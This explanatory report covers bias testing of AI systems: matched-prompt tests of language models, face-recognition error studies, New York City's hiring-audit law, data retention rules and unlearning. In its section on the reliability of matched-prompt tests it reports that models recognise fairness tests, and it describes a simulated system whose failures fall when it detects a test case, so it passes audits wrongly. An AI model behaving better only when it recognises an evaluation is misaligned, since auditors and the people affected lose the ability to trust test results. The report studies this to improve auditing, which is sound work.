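A language model can give many acceptable answers to the same question, so testers often compare how it treats different people. In a matched-prompt test, they send the model two requests that differ only in a detail associated with a group, such as a name. Economists developed the method by sending employers résumés that were identical except for the name.

*EQUITRIAGE* (2026) tests how models prioritise emergency patients. Its researchers built pairs of cases by changing the patient's gender and first name while keeping the symptoms, vital signs, medical history and medicines the same. They also changed the name and the gender separately to see which one affected the answer. Models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so testers must repeat identical prompts to measure that variation. A difference within a pair is evidence of bias only if it is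 larger than that variation.

Testers can also have people from several groups rate the same answers. Suppose a tenth of the raters belong to a religious minority and half of that minority find an answer insulting, while nobody else objects. The overall complaint rate is only 5%, so the testers need to report the minority's rate separately.

To compare languages, testers ask the same questions in each one and count the wrong or unhelpful answers. Native speakers should check the translations, because a badly translated question can make the model look worse than it is.

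### How reliable are matched-prompt tests?

Test results depend heavily on how testers signal a user's group to the model. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or a direct statement. Dialect and direct statements often produced a difference between Black and White users, while names and earlier conversations usually produced little. For legal advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, some signals suggested that the model favoured Black users and others that it favoured White users.

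A signal of group membership, such as a name, may also convey more than the tester intends. *AgentFairBench* (2026) tested two models on Hispanic names with no other information. One model judged the people to be foreign-born in 70% of ratings and the other in 100%, compared with at most 10% for names associated with Black or White Americans. A test using the Hispanic names might therefore measure a response to immigration instead of ethnicity. Dialect changes the wording of the request, so testers can't easily separate the effect of race from the effect of grammar.

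The format of a test can also affect the result. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five recent models with 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency care. The models scored applications, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In the rankings, appearing first in the list helped a candidate about as much as any measured demographic difference, and possibly more.

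That result doesn't prove that the models are fair. The researchers planted artificial gaps to check their method, and it found the large ones but could not reliably detect the smallest. They also used names as the only signal, and names usually showed little difference in Tonneau and colleagues' tests.

Models can often recognise a fairness test. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models applications that were identical except for the names, the models always ranked the candidates as tied. Afterwards, when asked what the request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. When the researchers varied the applications to disguise the test, the models mentioned fairness 2% of the time.

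A system that behaves better when it recognises a test could pass without being safe. deVadoss simulated a system with a true failure rate of 6%, just above the limit of 5%, whose failures fell by 60% whenever it recognised a test case. It wrongly passed 74% of the time if it recognised every test case, but only 0.2% of the time when the auditor secretly selected cases from normal use. Before a full launch, the agency could secretly select cases the same way during a small pilot.

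Rewording a prompt can also change the result. *BiAxisBias* (2026) found that results were unstable 10.5% of the time across three wordings of a prompt, compared with 6.3% across repeats of the same prompt. Changing the task also reversed which model was more biased in 9 of 28 pairs of models.

Developers' own reports often rely on narrower evidence. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined reports for 11 models released between April 2025 and March 2026. Each report in which it found bias testing used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, either alone or with one other test. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) argues that such questions don't reflect how people use chatbots and can't easily distinguish knowledge of a stereotype from acting on it.

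Artificial tests can still be useful. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found a strong correlation between bias measured on synthetic text and on real text. But a developer should test the task the model will perform, using several signals of group membership, wordings and formats, and should deliberately add a difference in treatment to check that the test detects it. If a test finds no difference between names in a hiring task, that is weak evidence that a legal advice chatbot treats people who write in dialect equally.

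### Testing for bias requires sensitive data

The agency can't calculate error rates by ethnicity unless it knows people's ethnicity. Collecting that information is risky, because someone could steal it or use it to discriminate. EU law gives extra protection to some kinds of data, including data on ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation. Age and type of phone don't get this protection, but information about a facial injury can count as health data.

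The Omnibus put the rules on using such data to find and correct bias into a new Article 4a of the AI Act. The European Commission had proposed a broader permission. The EU's data protection authorities recommended in January 2026 that the use should remain strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review, and lawmakers restored that condition, as Cooley explains. Under the European Union's final text, an organisation must meet all of these conditions:

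- It cannot do the work effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
- It limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including replacing names with codes.
- It controls and records who has access.
- It does not pass the data to other parties or let them access it.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
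- It records why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

Only providers of high-risk systems had this permission before. Lawmakers widened it partly because bias can also come from how an organisation uses a system. With the wider permission, the agency could test the face matcher even if the high-risk rules do not cover it.

These safeguards make misuse less likely, but they make testing harder. The ban on access by other parties could complicate an outside audit, and lawyers may disagree about whether it covers an auditor working on the agency's behalf. Deleting the data protects people from a later leak, but the agency may have to collect it again when the provider updates the model.

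Another option is to pay volunteers who explicitly agree to the use of their data for testing. Claimants may not feel free to refuse a request from the agency that pays their benefits, so the agency should recruit people who don't depend on it. It would then have to make sure the volunteers resemble its claimants, including in how old their phones are.

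## What have group tests found, and do mandatory bias audits work?

Group tests have found large differences in how well face software works for different groups of people. Several companies improved their products within months of a critical test. British police raised a match threshold to reduce bias in their software, then reversed the change a month later because it produced fewer leads. New York City required bias audits for some hiring software, but few employers have published one.

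### Gender Shades and its follow-up

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Existing test sets contained few darker-skinned women, so they collected pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and sorted them by skin type. The programs' overall error rates ranged from 6% to 12%. The highest error rate for any program was 0.8% on lighter-skinned men and 34.7% on darker-skinned women.

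All three companies released new versions within months, and Microsoft and IBM said they had changed their training data. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini then repeated the test and added two companies.

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, first test | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
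| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

Amazon and Kairos had error rates close to those in the first test, which suggests that the improvement came more from public criticism than from general progress in the industry. But five companies are a small sample, and the three tested first could have tuned their software to photographs like those in the test.

### NIST's tests of face recognition

Recognising someone's face is a different task from guessing their gender, and the main evidence on it comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) used photographs from government databases, some of which recorded country of birth but not race. NIST therefore limited the analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration, where country of birth is a reasonable guide to race.

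NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. In one-to-one matching, the method the benefits agency uses, false positives were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for White faces. Some algorithms developed in Asia showed no gap between Asian and White faces. Their training data may explain this, but the study did not investigate causes. In one-to-many searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots, false positives were more common for African American women. The algorithms with the smallest gaps were also among the most accurate, so buyers could get fairer results without giving up accuracy.

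NIST continues to test algorithms that developers submit. Its *FRTE Demographics* has a table, last updated in March 2025, that compares false match rates across 50 combinations of region, age and sex. Differences remain very large even for good software. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), by the face-matching software vendor CaraComp, cites research on the best-performing system of March 2025. Its false positive rate among women over 65 from West Africa was 358 times the rate among men from Eastern Europe between the ages of 35 and 50. The figure probably comes from NIST's table.

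How much a ratio of 358 matters depends on how an organisation uses the software. Suppose the false match rate is 1 in a million for the best-served group and 358 in a million for the worst-served. In a one-to-one check, an impostor from the worst-served group has only about a 1 in 2,800 chance of being accepted. But if police search a database of 1,000 people from the same group as the person in the photograph, and the software compares the photograph with each of them separately, the chance of at least one false match is 0.1% for the best-served group and 30% for the worst-served.

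The benefits agency's wrongful rejections are false negatives, which depend heavily on picture quality. False positives, by contrast, occur even with excellent photographs, as NIST explains. Poor lighting can under-expose dark skin, and a badly adjusted camera can distort the faces of very tall or short people. Better instructions for taking the photograph might therefore help rejected claimants more than a new algorithm would.

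### The UK police database

British police use face recognition to compare a picture of an unknown person, often from CCTV, with about 19 million photographs taken in custody. They run about 25,000 of these searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned the tests from the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute.

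The laboratory reused photographs of 401 volunteers from a Metropolitan Police dataset, collected in 2022 to test a different algorithm. It searched for these people among about 180,000 custody images, balanced by sex and across three ethnic groups. It ran 3,513 searches for people whose picture was in the database and 3,914 for people whose picture was not. Any result above the match threshold in the second set was a false positive. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives these results:

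| Match threshold | Correct person found, everyone | False positives, White | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black | False positives, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

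At a threshold of 0.80, about 99 in every 1,000 searches for a Black woman who was not in the database returned at least one wrong person, compared with 1 in 1,000 for a White woman. The risk from this error falls on people in the custody database, whom police might investigate for a crime they had nothing to do with, and not on the person in the CCTV picture.

The exact ratios are less reliable than the finding that a gap exists. The standard error of the 0.04% false positive rate for White people is as large as the rate, which would happen if every false positive came from one volunteer's photographs. One more such volunteer could have halved the ratio of the Black rate to the White rate. There is still little doubt that the gap exists, since chance would produce one that large less than once in 1,000 tests.

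Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false positives but made the software miss some groups more often than others. It then found the correct person in 97.9% of searches for Asian people, 91.3% for White people and 86.9% for Black people. A threshold of 0.85 looks like a reasonable compromise on these figures, but the volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed. The software could miss many more people at that threshold when searching with blurred CCTV pictures.

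Who is wrongly flagged also depends on whom police search for. When the National Physical Laboratory adjusted its figures at a threshold of 0.70 to match the mix of people police arrest, Black women's share of the wrong top-ranked candidates fell from 37% to 9%, because police arrest relatively few Black women. Searching for fewer Black women lowers the number wrongly flagged, but it doesn't make a search for a Black woman more accurate.

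### What the police did with the results

The Home Office received draft findings of bias in March 2024, according to a minister's answer on Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026). Police chiefs learned of the bias that September and ordered a higher threshold. Wilding and Boffey reported from internal documents, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, that the chiefs reversed the order a month later after forces complained about losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%.

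The police had reason for concern, because some of the lost leads could have identified violent offenders. But the documents, as reported, do not give the share of lost leads that were correct, so nobody can tell how much crime-solving the police lost by reducing false matches. The forces could have found out by following up a sample of the leads that appeared only at the lower threshold.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. But the Home Office wrote that at the police's operational setting, the software found the correct person in over 99% of test searches. In the laboratory's results, that happened only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the false positive rate for Black women was at least 9.9%. The Home Office said the bias arose in "a limited set of circumstances".

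The public learned of the results in December 2025. The data protection regulator had learned of the bias only the week before, according to the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The police were using an old version of the software, and its manufacturer had reduced the errors in later versions, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. An upgrade might have reduced the bias without losing the police so many leads.

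Essex Police paused its live face-recognition cameras after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

The Home Office's main defence was that a trained operator and an investigator check every possible match. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reported that in November 2026, police inspectors found that some investigators didn't know a match was only a lead that needed further enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers had relied too heavily on the software. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still biased. CaraComp reports from the inspection that 74% of the 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 returned a possible match. The count may not cover the same searches as the 2024 figures, but the match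 rate suggests that police had not gone back to the stricter setting.

Nobody has established how many people the false matches harmed. Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but officers may have questioned people without recording that the software had flagged them.

The government has bought a replacement algorithm. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of its tests describes settings at which the algorithm is highly accurate and shows no significant difference between groups. Wilding and Boffey reported that it would be in use in 2026, but the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) now says police can start using it in 2027. The government also plans to require independent bias testing and to create a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. Under such a law, a decision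 to go back to a lower threshold would at least face outside scrutiny.

### Language models in hiring

Tests of hiring software have usually found much smaller gaps. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 résumés. They assigned names randomly so that qualifications did not differ systematically between groups. The models scored women higher than similarly qualified men, and gave Black men lower scores. At a given cut-off, the differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

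Newer models may no longer show this effect. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant gaps in the five recent models they tested, though their method could have missed very small ones. But in Tonneau and colleagues' tests, dialect affected models' advice more than names did, so an employer still can't assume that a newer model treats all applicants equally.

A small gap can still affect many people. If an employer uses a model to screen 100,000 applicants from one group, a gap of two percentage points affects about 2,000 of them. That gap would also easily pass the four-fifths rule.

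### What New York City's audit law requires

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in 2023, and the city began enforcing it that July. Employers may use an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

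The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. For a tool that selects candidates, this is the ratio of selection rates used in the four-fifths rule. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates instead of the selection rate.

An impact ratio based on the median score can miss a large gap in who gets interviewed. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The impact ratio for women is 92% (48 ÷ 52). If the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, and these are 15 men and 5 women, the ratio for interviews is 33% (5 ÷ 15). The employer could correctly publish 92%, although men are three times as likely to get an interview.

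The law doesn't require a test for age or disability, so a tool could reject nearly everyone over 50 without affecting the audit. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that employers can also exclude some historical data, such as particular periods, if they disclose the choice. The rules let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what further evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

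An auditor does not count as independent if they helped develop, distribute or use the tool, work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. The employer or vendor may still choose the auditor and pay for the audit.

The law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 30% has complied and may keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant could still sue under ordinary discrimination law. Employers therefore have a reason not to publish bad results, which the applicant's lawyer could use as evidence. The fine for not publishing is at most $500 for a first violation and at most $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

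### Few employers posted an audit

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (fewer than 5%) and notices to candidates from 13.

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used automated tools. Others could decide that the law didn't cover their tools, because it applies only when a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer could conclude that its recruiters give the score no more weight than the interview, and do nothing further. It doesn't have to publish that conclusion or send it to the city.

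Wright and colleagues call this problem "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law. If the employer has also posted no notice, applicants may not know that software rejected them, and so have no reason to complain.

### What the state's auditors found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. New York State's Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The audit found enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

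The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 possible cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

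DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reported that the department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. In April 2026, RiskTemplate was still predicting tougher enforcement. Better enforcement could help the department find employers that ignored the law, but the law would still have no pass mark and require no test for age bias.

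### Weak enforcement, weak design or the wrong tool?

The Comptroller's results are the best evidence that enforcement was part of the problem. Staff who looked harder found 17 possible violations under the existing law, so the department could have done much more without changing its wording. Regular inspections would also make employers less confident that they could treat a tool as exempt without being questioned.

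But enforcement can't fix the law's design. Even if every employer complied, nobody would have to act on the resulting ratios, some of which are based on a median that has little to do with who gets an interview. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) also identifies problems with the law's metrics, the groups it covers and the reliability of the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino work for an auditing firm that sells software for these audits, so they have an interest in keeping audits compulsory, but they are criticizing the law that creates their market.

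The city could fix several of these faults. It could require every employer that uses hiring software to register it, including employers that consider their software exempt, which would also have to explain why. Auditors could calculate the ratio at the cut-off the employer actually uses. The city could also require employers whose ratio falls below a set level to justify the tool or stop using it. However, a strict pass mark might lead employers to adjust scores by race or sex to reach it, which can itself be illegal.

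Some critics argue that audits are the wrong remedy. An impact ratio can't show whether the software picks good workers, whether the employer needs it, or what should happen to people it has already rejected. A published audit can also make a poor product look trustworthy. These critics think the city should instead ban the riskiest tools or make it easier for rejected applicants to sue.

The face-recognition tests are evidence against the broadest form of that argument. Buolamwini and Gebru tested every company's software on the same photographs and published the results by name, so customers could compare the products, and the companies improved them. New York's audits use different applicants for each tool or employer, which makes comparison difficult. The UK laboratory's test also found a serious bias. Police had a setting that reduced the bias, but they were free to abandon that setting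 because no law required them to act on the result.

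## How long may data be kept, and how long must records be kept?

Privacy law mostly sets maximum periods for keeping personal data, while AI and employment laws mostly set minimum periods for keeping records of how a system works and what it decided. Both kinds of rule can apply to the same file at the benefits agency. The agency should delete a claimant's photograph when it no longer needs it, but if the face matcher wrongly rejected her, that photograph may be her best evidence of the error.

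### Why the agency has to decide before launch

The agency can delete a photograph only if it knows where all the copies are, including any in the error reports that the software sends to its provider. Engineers can give every file an expiry date when the system creates it. If they add the dates two years later, they first have to work out what each file was for.

Companies also find new uses for old data. In 2014 the founder of Clarifai, a face-recognition company, wrote to a co-founder of the dating site OkCupid that it "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data", according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). The FTC alleged that OkCupid gave Clarifai access to nearly three million users' photographs without restricting how it could use them. Photographs that people had posted to find a date became training data for face recognition.

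Stored verification photos also attract thieves. In July 2025 hackers broke into an old storage system at Tea, an app on which women share warnings about men, and took about 13,000 selfies and identity documents that users had submitted to verify their accounts. Tea said it had kept them because of law-enforcement requirements on cyberbullying.

Illinois requires companies to plan early for deleting biometric data. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), a company that holds fingerprints, scans of face geometry or similar data must publish a retention schedule. In the Illinois Appellate Court's *Mora v. J&M Plating, Inc* (2022), a worker sued an employer that had held his biometric data for four years before adopting a schedule. The trial court found no deadline in the law and ruled for the employer, but the appeal court reversed. According to the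 law firm Thompson Coburn's *Illinois appeals court holds that BIPA Section 15(a) requires retention and destruction* (2022), the ruling requires a company to have a schedule as soon as it possesses the data.

### Maximum and minimum periods

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers both training data and data about the people a system is used on. Under its storage limitation principle, an organisation may keep data that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires. *How long should personal data be held*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, explains that the GDPR sets no fixed periods for different types of data. Each organisation has to choose a period and defend it. *The principle of retention limitation*, from Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, quotes the GDPR's recitals, which call for limiting storage to a "strict minimum" and setting time limits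 for deletion or periodic review.

Other laws give numbers, or at least a definite event that ends the period.

| Material | Law | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and data about affected people | GDPR | No longer than the purpose requires |
| Biometric data held by a company | Illinois biometric law | Until it has served its purpose, or three years after the person's last contact, whichever is sooner |
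| Sensitive data used to find bias | EU AI Act | Until the organisation has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever is sooner |
| Logs of a high-risk system | EU AI Act | At least six months |
| Technical documentation of a high-risk system | EU AI Act | Ten years after the system goes on sale or into use |
| Automated-decision data in employment | California civil rights rules | At least four years |
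| Privacy risk assessments | California privacy rules | Five years after completion or as long as the processing lasts, whichever is longer |
| Records that show compliance | Colorado SB 26-189 | At least three years |

The Illinois law has unusual force because individuals can sue. They can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if these are higher. But the law exempts government agencies and contractors when they work for them, so it wouldn't cover the benefits agency or its provider's work for the agency. An employer that used the same software to check in its staff would have to comply.

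The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months. Providers must do the same for any logs they control. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so it may be longer. But the six-month minimum does not apply where other law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. A deployer therefore can't use the AI Act to justify keeping every photograph for six months. It can log that a comparison took place, and its result, without keeping the photographs.

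The ten-year rule covers the technical file, the quality-management records and any decisions by outside assessors, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 18*. EU countries must decide how to keep these papers available if the provider goes bankrupt. The ten years start when the system goes on the market, so if an agency uses the same software for 12 years, the provider's duty to keep the file could end while the agency is still using it. Like the other high-risk rules, these periods do not apply yet.

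In Colorado, developers must keep records for three years after creating them, and deployers for three years after each decision. The Colorado General Assembly listed version numbers and change logs among the records to keep. These could show an investigator which version of a hiring tool rejected someone, but not necessarily what data about that person it used. California's employment rules go further, requiring employers since October 2025 to keep the automated-decision data itself, according to the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025).

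California's privacy regulator and attorney general can also demand a company's risk assessment with 30 days' notice (*California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, by the law firm Manatt).

### A retention schedule for the face matcher

If claimants have 90 days to challenge a rejection, the agency and its provider could adopt the schedule in the table below. The periods are illustrative, except for the legal minimums.

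| Material | Keep for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Face templates | Seconds, until the software has computed the score | The agency can recreate them from the photographs, and a claimant can't replace a stolen face |
| Photographs, claim accepted | 30 days | The agency writes to the claimant's known address, and a victim of impersonation has time to reply |
| Photographs, claim rejected | 90 days, or until any appeal ends | They show whether the software or the picture was at fault |
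| Log of score, threshold, software version, phone type, age band and result of the staff check, under a code | 12 months | Exceeds the six-month minimum and covers a full year of claims |
| Key that links codes to names | 12 months, stored separately | A claimant can find her own record, but analysts don't see names |
| Monthly counts of rejections and abandoned claims by group | Life of the system | They reveal trends without identifying anyone, if the agency merges very small groups |
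| Ethnicity and health data from bias tests | Until the corrected software passes a retest, and at most 12 months | EU law requires deletion once the bias is corrected |
| Training photographs from the paid study | Three years, with a yearly review | The provider needs them to fix faults, and participants agreed to this use |
| Training photographs from the printing app | Delete now | The customers agreed only to storage and printing |
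| Datasheet, test reports and impact assessment | At least ten years | Matches the EU rule and involves little personal data |
| Backups | 30 days, then overwrite | Otherwise deleted files would survive there |

The templates have the shortest retention period because an attacker can use one to rebuild a face well enough to fool a face matcher, as Mai and colleagues showed in 2018 in *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates*.

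The schedule greatly reduces how many photographs a thief could take. An agency that received 200,000 claims a year and kept everything for three years would hold photographs from 600,000 claims. Under the schedule, its live database would hold photographs from about 17,000 claims, plus any under appeal. The 17,000 is the sum of 30 days of accepted claims (196,000 × 30/365, or about 16,100) and 90 days of rejected ones (4,000 × 90/365, or about 1,000).

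### When a rejected claimant needs the record

Suppose the software rejects a claimant on 1 March, and in November she reads that it often fails people her age. The agency deleted her photographs at the end of May. The log still shows her score, the software version and the result of the staff check, but nobody can tell whether her picture was good enough to pass.

The agency could avoid this by keeping all rejected photographs for years, but that would expose thousands of people to the risk of a leak so that a few could bring late claims. It would be better to keep the evidence only when someone complains. EU law lets people ask an organisation to keep data it would otherwise delete if they need it for a legal claim. That right helps only people who know about it in time, so the rejection letter should explain it, give the deletion date and offer a copy of the photographs.

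Codes let an auditor examine a year of decisions without seeing names, but the records still count as personal data because someone holds the key that links the codes to the names.

The agency can keep counts for longer than individual records, which helps it test small groups. If 1,000 of its claimants each year are over 85, six months of logs contain only about 500 of them. A fair test against the 2% limit needs about 1,300 people, or nearly 16 months of claims. The agency can add up monthly counts over that period even after it has deleted the individual records. But it can use the counts to answer only the questions it thought of in advance. If someone later suspects that the age of the document photograph matters, and the agency never counted rejections that way, it will have to collect new data.

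### The order to keep deleted chats

A court can override a company's retention schedule. OpenAI normally removes deleted ChatGPT conversations from its systems within 30 days. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered it to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, because the New York Times was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to search the logs for evidence. The order covered most consumer accounts and many business customers who used the API, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025).

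According to the law firm Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, the court reasoned that even short-lived data can matter once a lawsuit has begun, and that it was too early to decide whether the burden was proportionate. There is a good argument for that caution, because nobody can recover a deleted log that later turns out to be important. But it disadvantaged users who had no part in the dispute and had deliberately deleted their chats.

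OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, including chats that users had deleted, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 website domains that the news publishers had named. The order set no date for deleting any of these logs.

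OpenAI said only a small, audited legal and security team could access the saved data. But in November 2025 the court ordered the company to give the plaintiffs a separate sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

The May order did not affect business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI had never stored their prompts or the answers. The benefits agency could protect its templates in the same way. It should tell claimants that a court may extend the deletion date for the photographs it does store. If the agency is itself sued, it could offer to preserve a random sample of claims instead of all of them.

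### Data that survives inside the model

Deleting a training set may not delete everything in it, because models can memorise some of their training examples. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with the captions of the 350,000 images that appeared most often in its training data, and recovered near-copies of 109 of them. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues got Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to reproduce about 77% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word, without bypassing its safeguards.

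Both results come from material that probably appeared many times in the training data, so they exaggerate the risk to a photograph that appears once. A face matcher also produces scores, not pictures. But Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart showed in 2015 that an attacker who knew only a person's name could extract a recognisable picture of the person's face from a small face-recognition model. That model was trained to name particular people, which makes it easier to attack than software that compares two photographs. The provider should try such attacks on its own model before release and put the results in the technical file.

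The surest way to remove someone's data from a model is to retrain the model without it. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule and colleagues, 2019) proposes reducing the retraining needed by dividing the data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining the models' answers. If the face matcher's provider had put the data from the 40,000 printing-app customers in a separate part, it could now discard the model trained on that part and keep the rest. But each model learns from less data, which can reduce accuracy.

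Developers of large language models can rarely afford to retrain for each request, so researchers have looked for ways to remove information from a finished model, with discouraging results. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) that models treated with unlearning methods meant to preserve their other abilities kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. When the researchers compressed the models, a routine step that makes them cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%. Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained treated models on some of the removed facts, and the models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on other removed facts. Much of the information had apparently stayed in the weights. These experiments tested knowledge in text models, so they are weak evidence about face matchers, and newer methods may do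 better. A provider that relies on unlearning should have to show that its model passes this kind of test.

Developers can also limit memorisation by training with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single person's data can change the model much. This can make differences between groups worse. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019) found that it reduced accuracy most for groups with few examples, including darker-skinned faces in a gender classifier. A provider that adopts it needs to repeat its group tests.

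### When a model counts as personal data

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a trained model is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance that someone could extract personal data from it, or obtain such data through ordinary queries, is insignificant. Regulators have to judge this case by case, considering all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

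If the face matcher still contains personal data and the provider trained it unlawfully, the agency deploying it may also be using it unlawfully. The Board expects a deployer to check how the provider obtained the data, in as much depth as the risk requires. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later operation, and the earlier breach does not affect that operation. The provider can still face penalties for the breach. According to the opinion, regulators can order a developer to erase the unlawful data or, if lesser measures would not be enough, the whole dataset or the model.

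### Orders to destroy models

US regulators have already ordered companies to destroy models. Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, promised to delete the pictures of people who deactivated their accounts but kept them. In 2021 the FTC made it delete the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photographs and videos, as Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* reported. If the company had deleted only the photographs, it could have kept using the models built from them.

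*Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* describes how the FTC first ordered the deletion of models in 2019, when they had been built on unlawfully collected data, and how regulators and litigants have since sought this remedy more widely. Rite Aid's 2023 settlement required it to delete "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part" from customers' photographs and videos, according to the law firm Mintz (2024), although the FTC's main complaint was about how the chain had used face recognition. The FTC also ordered Amazon's Ring in 2023 to delete algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Algorithm disgorgement* noted.

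The printing app supplied data on 40,000 of the 150,000 people used to train the face matcher. An order like Rite Aid's would still cover the entire model, because it applies to models built "in whole or in part" from the disputed data. The agency would then lose its software, so its contract should require the provider to record which data went into each version and to keep ready a version trained without the disputed data.

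The FTC may now be less willing to order companies to delete data or models. Its March 2026 settlement with OkCupid prohibits the company from misrepresenting its privacy practices, but the announced terms do not mention deletion. The law firm Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) points out that the settlement also lacks the continuing compliance duties found in many earlier privacy orders. On the day of the settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said that people see deletion orders as "the more extreme measures" but that all options remained open, according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*.

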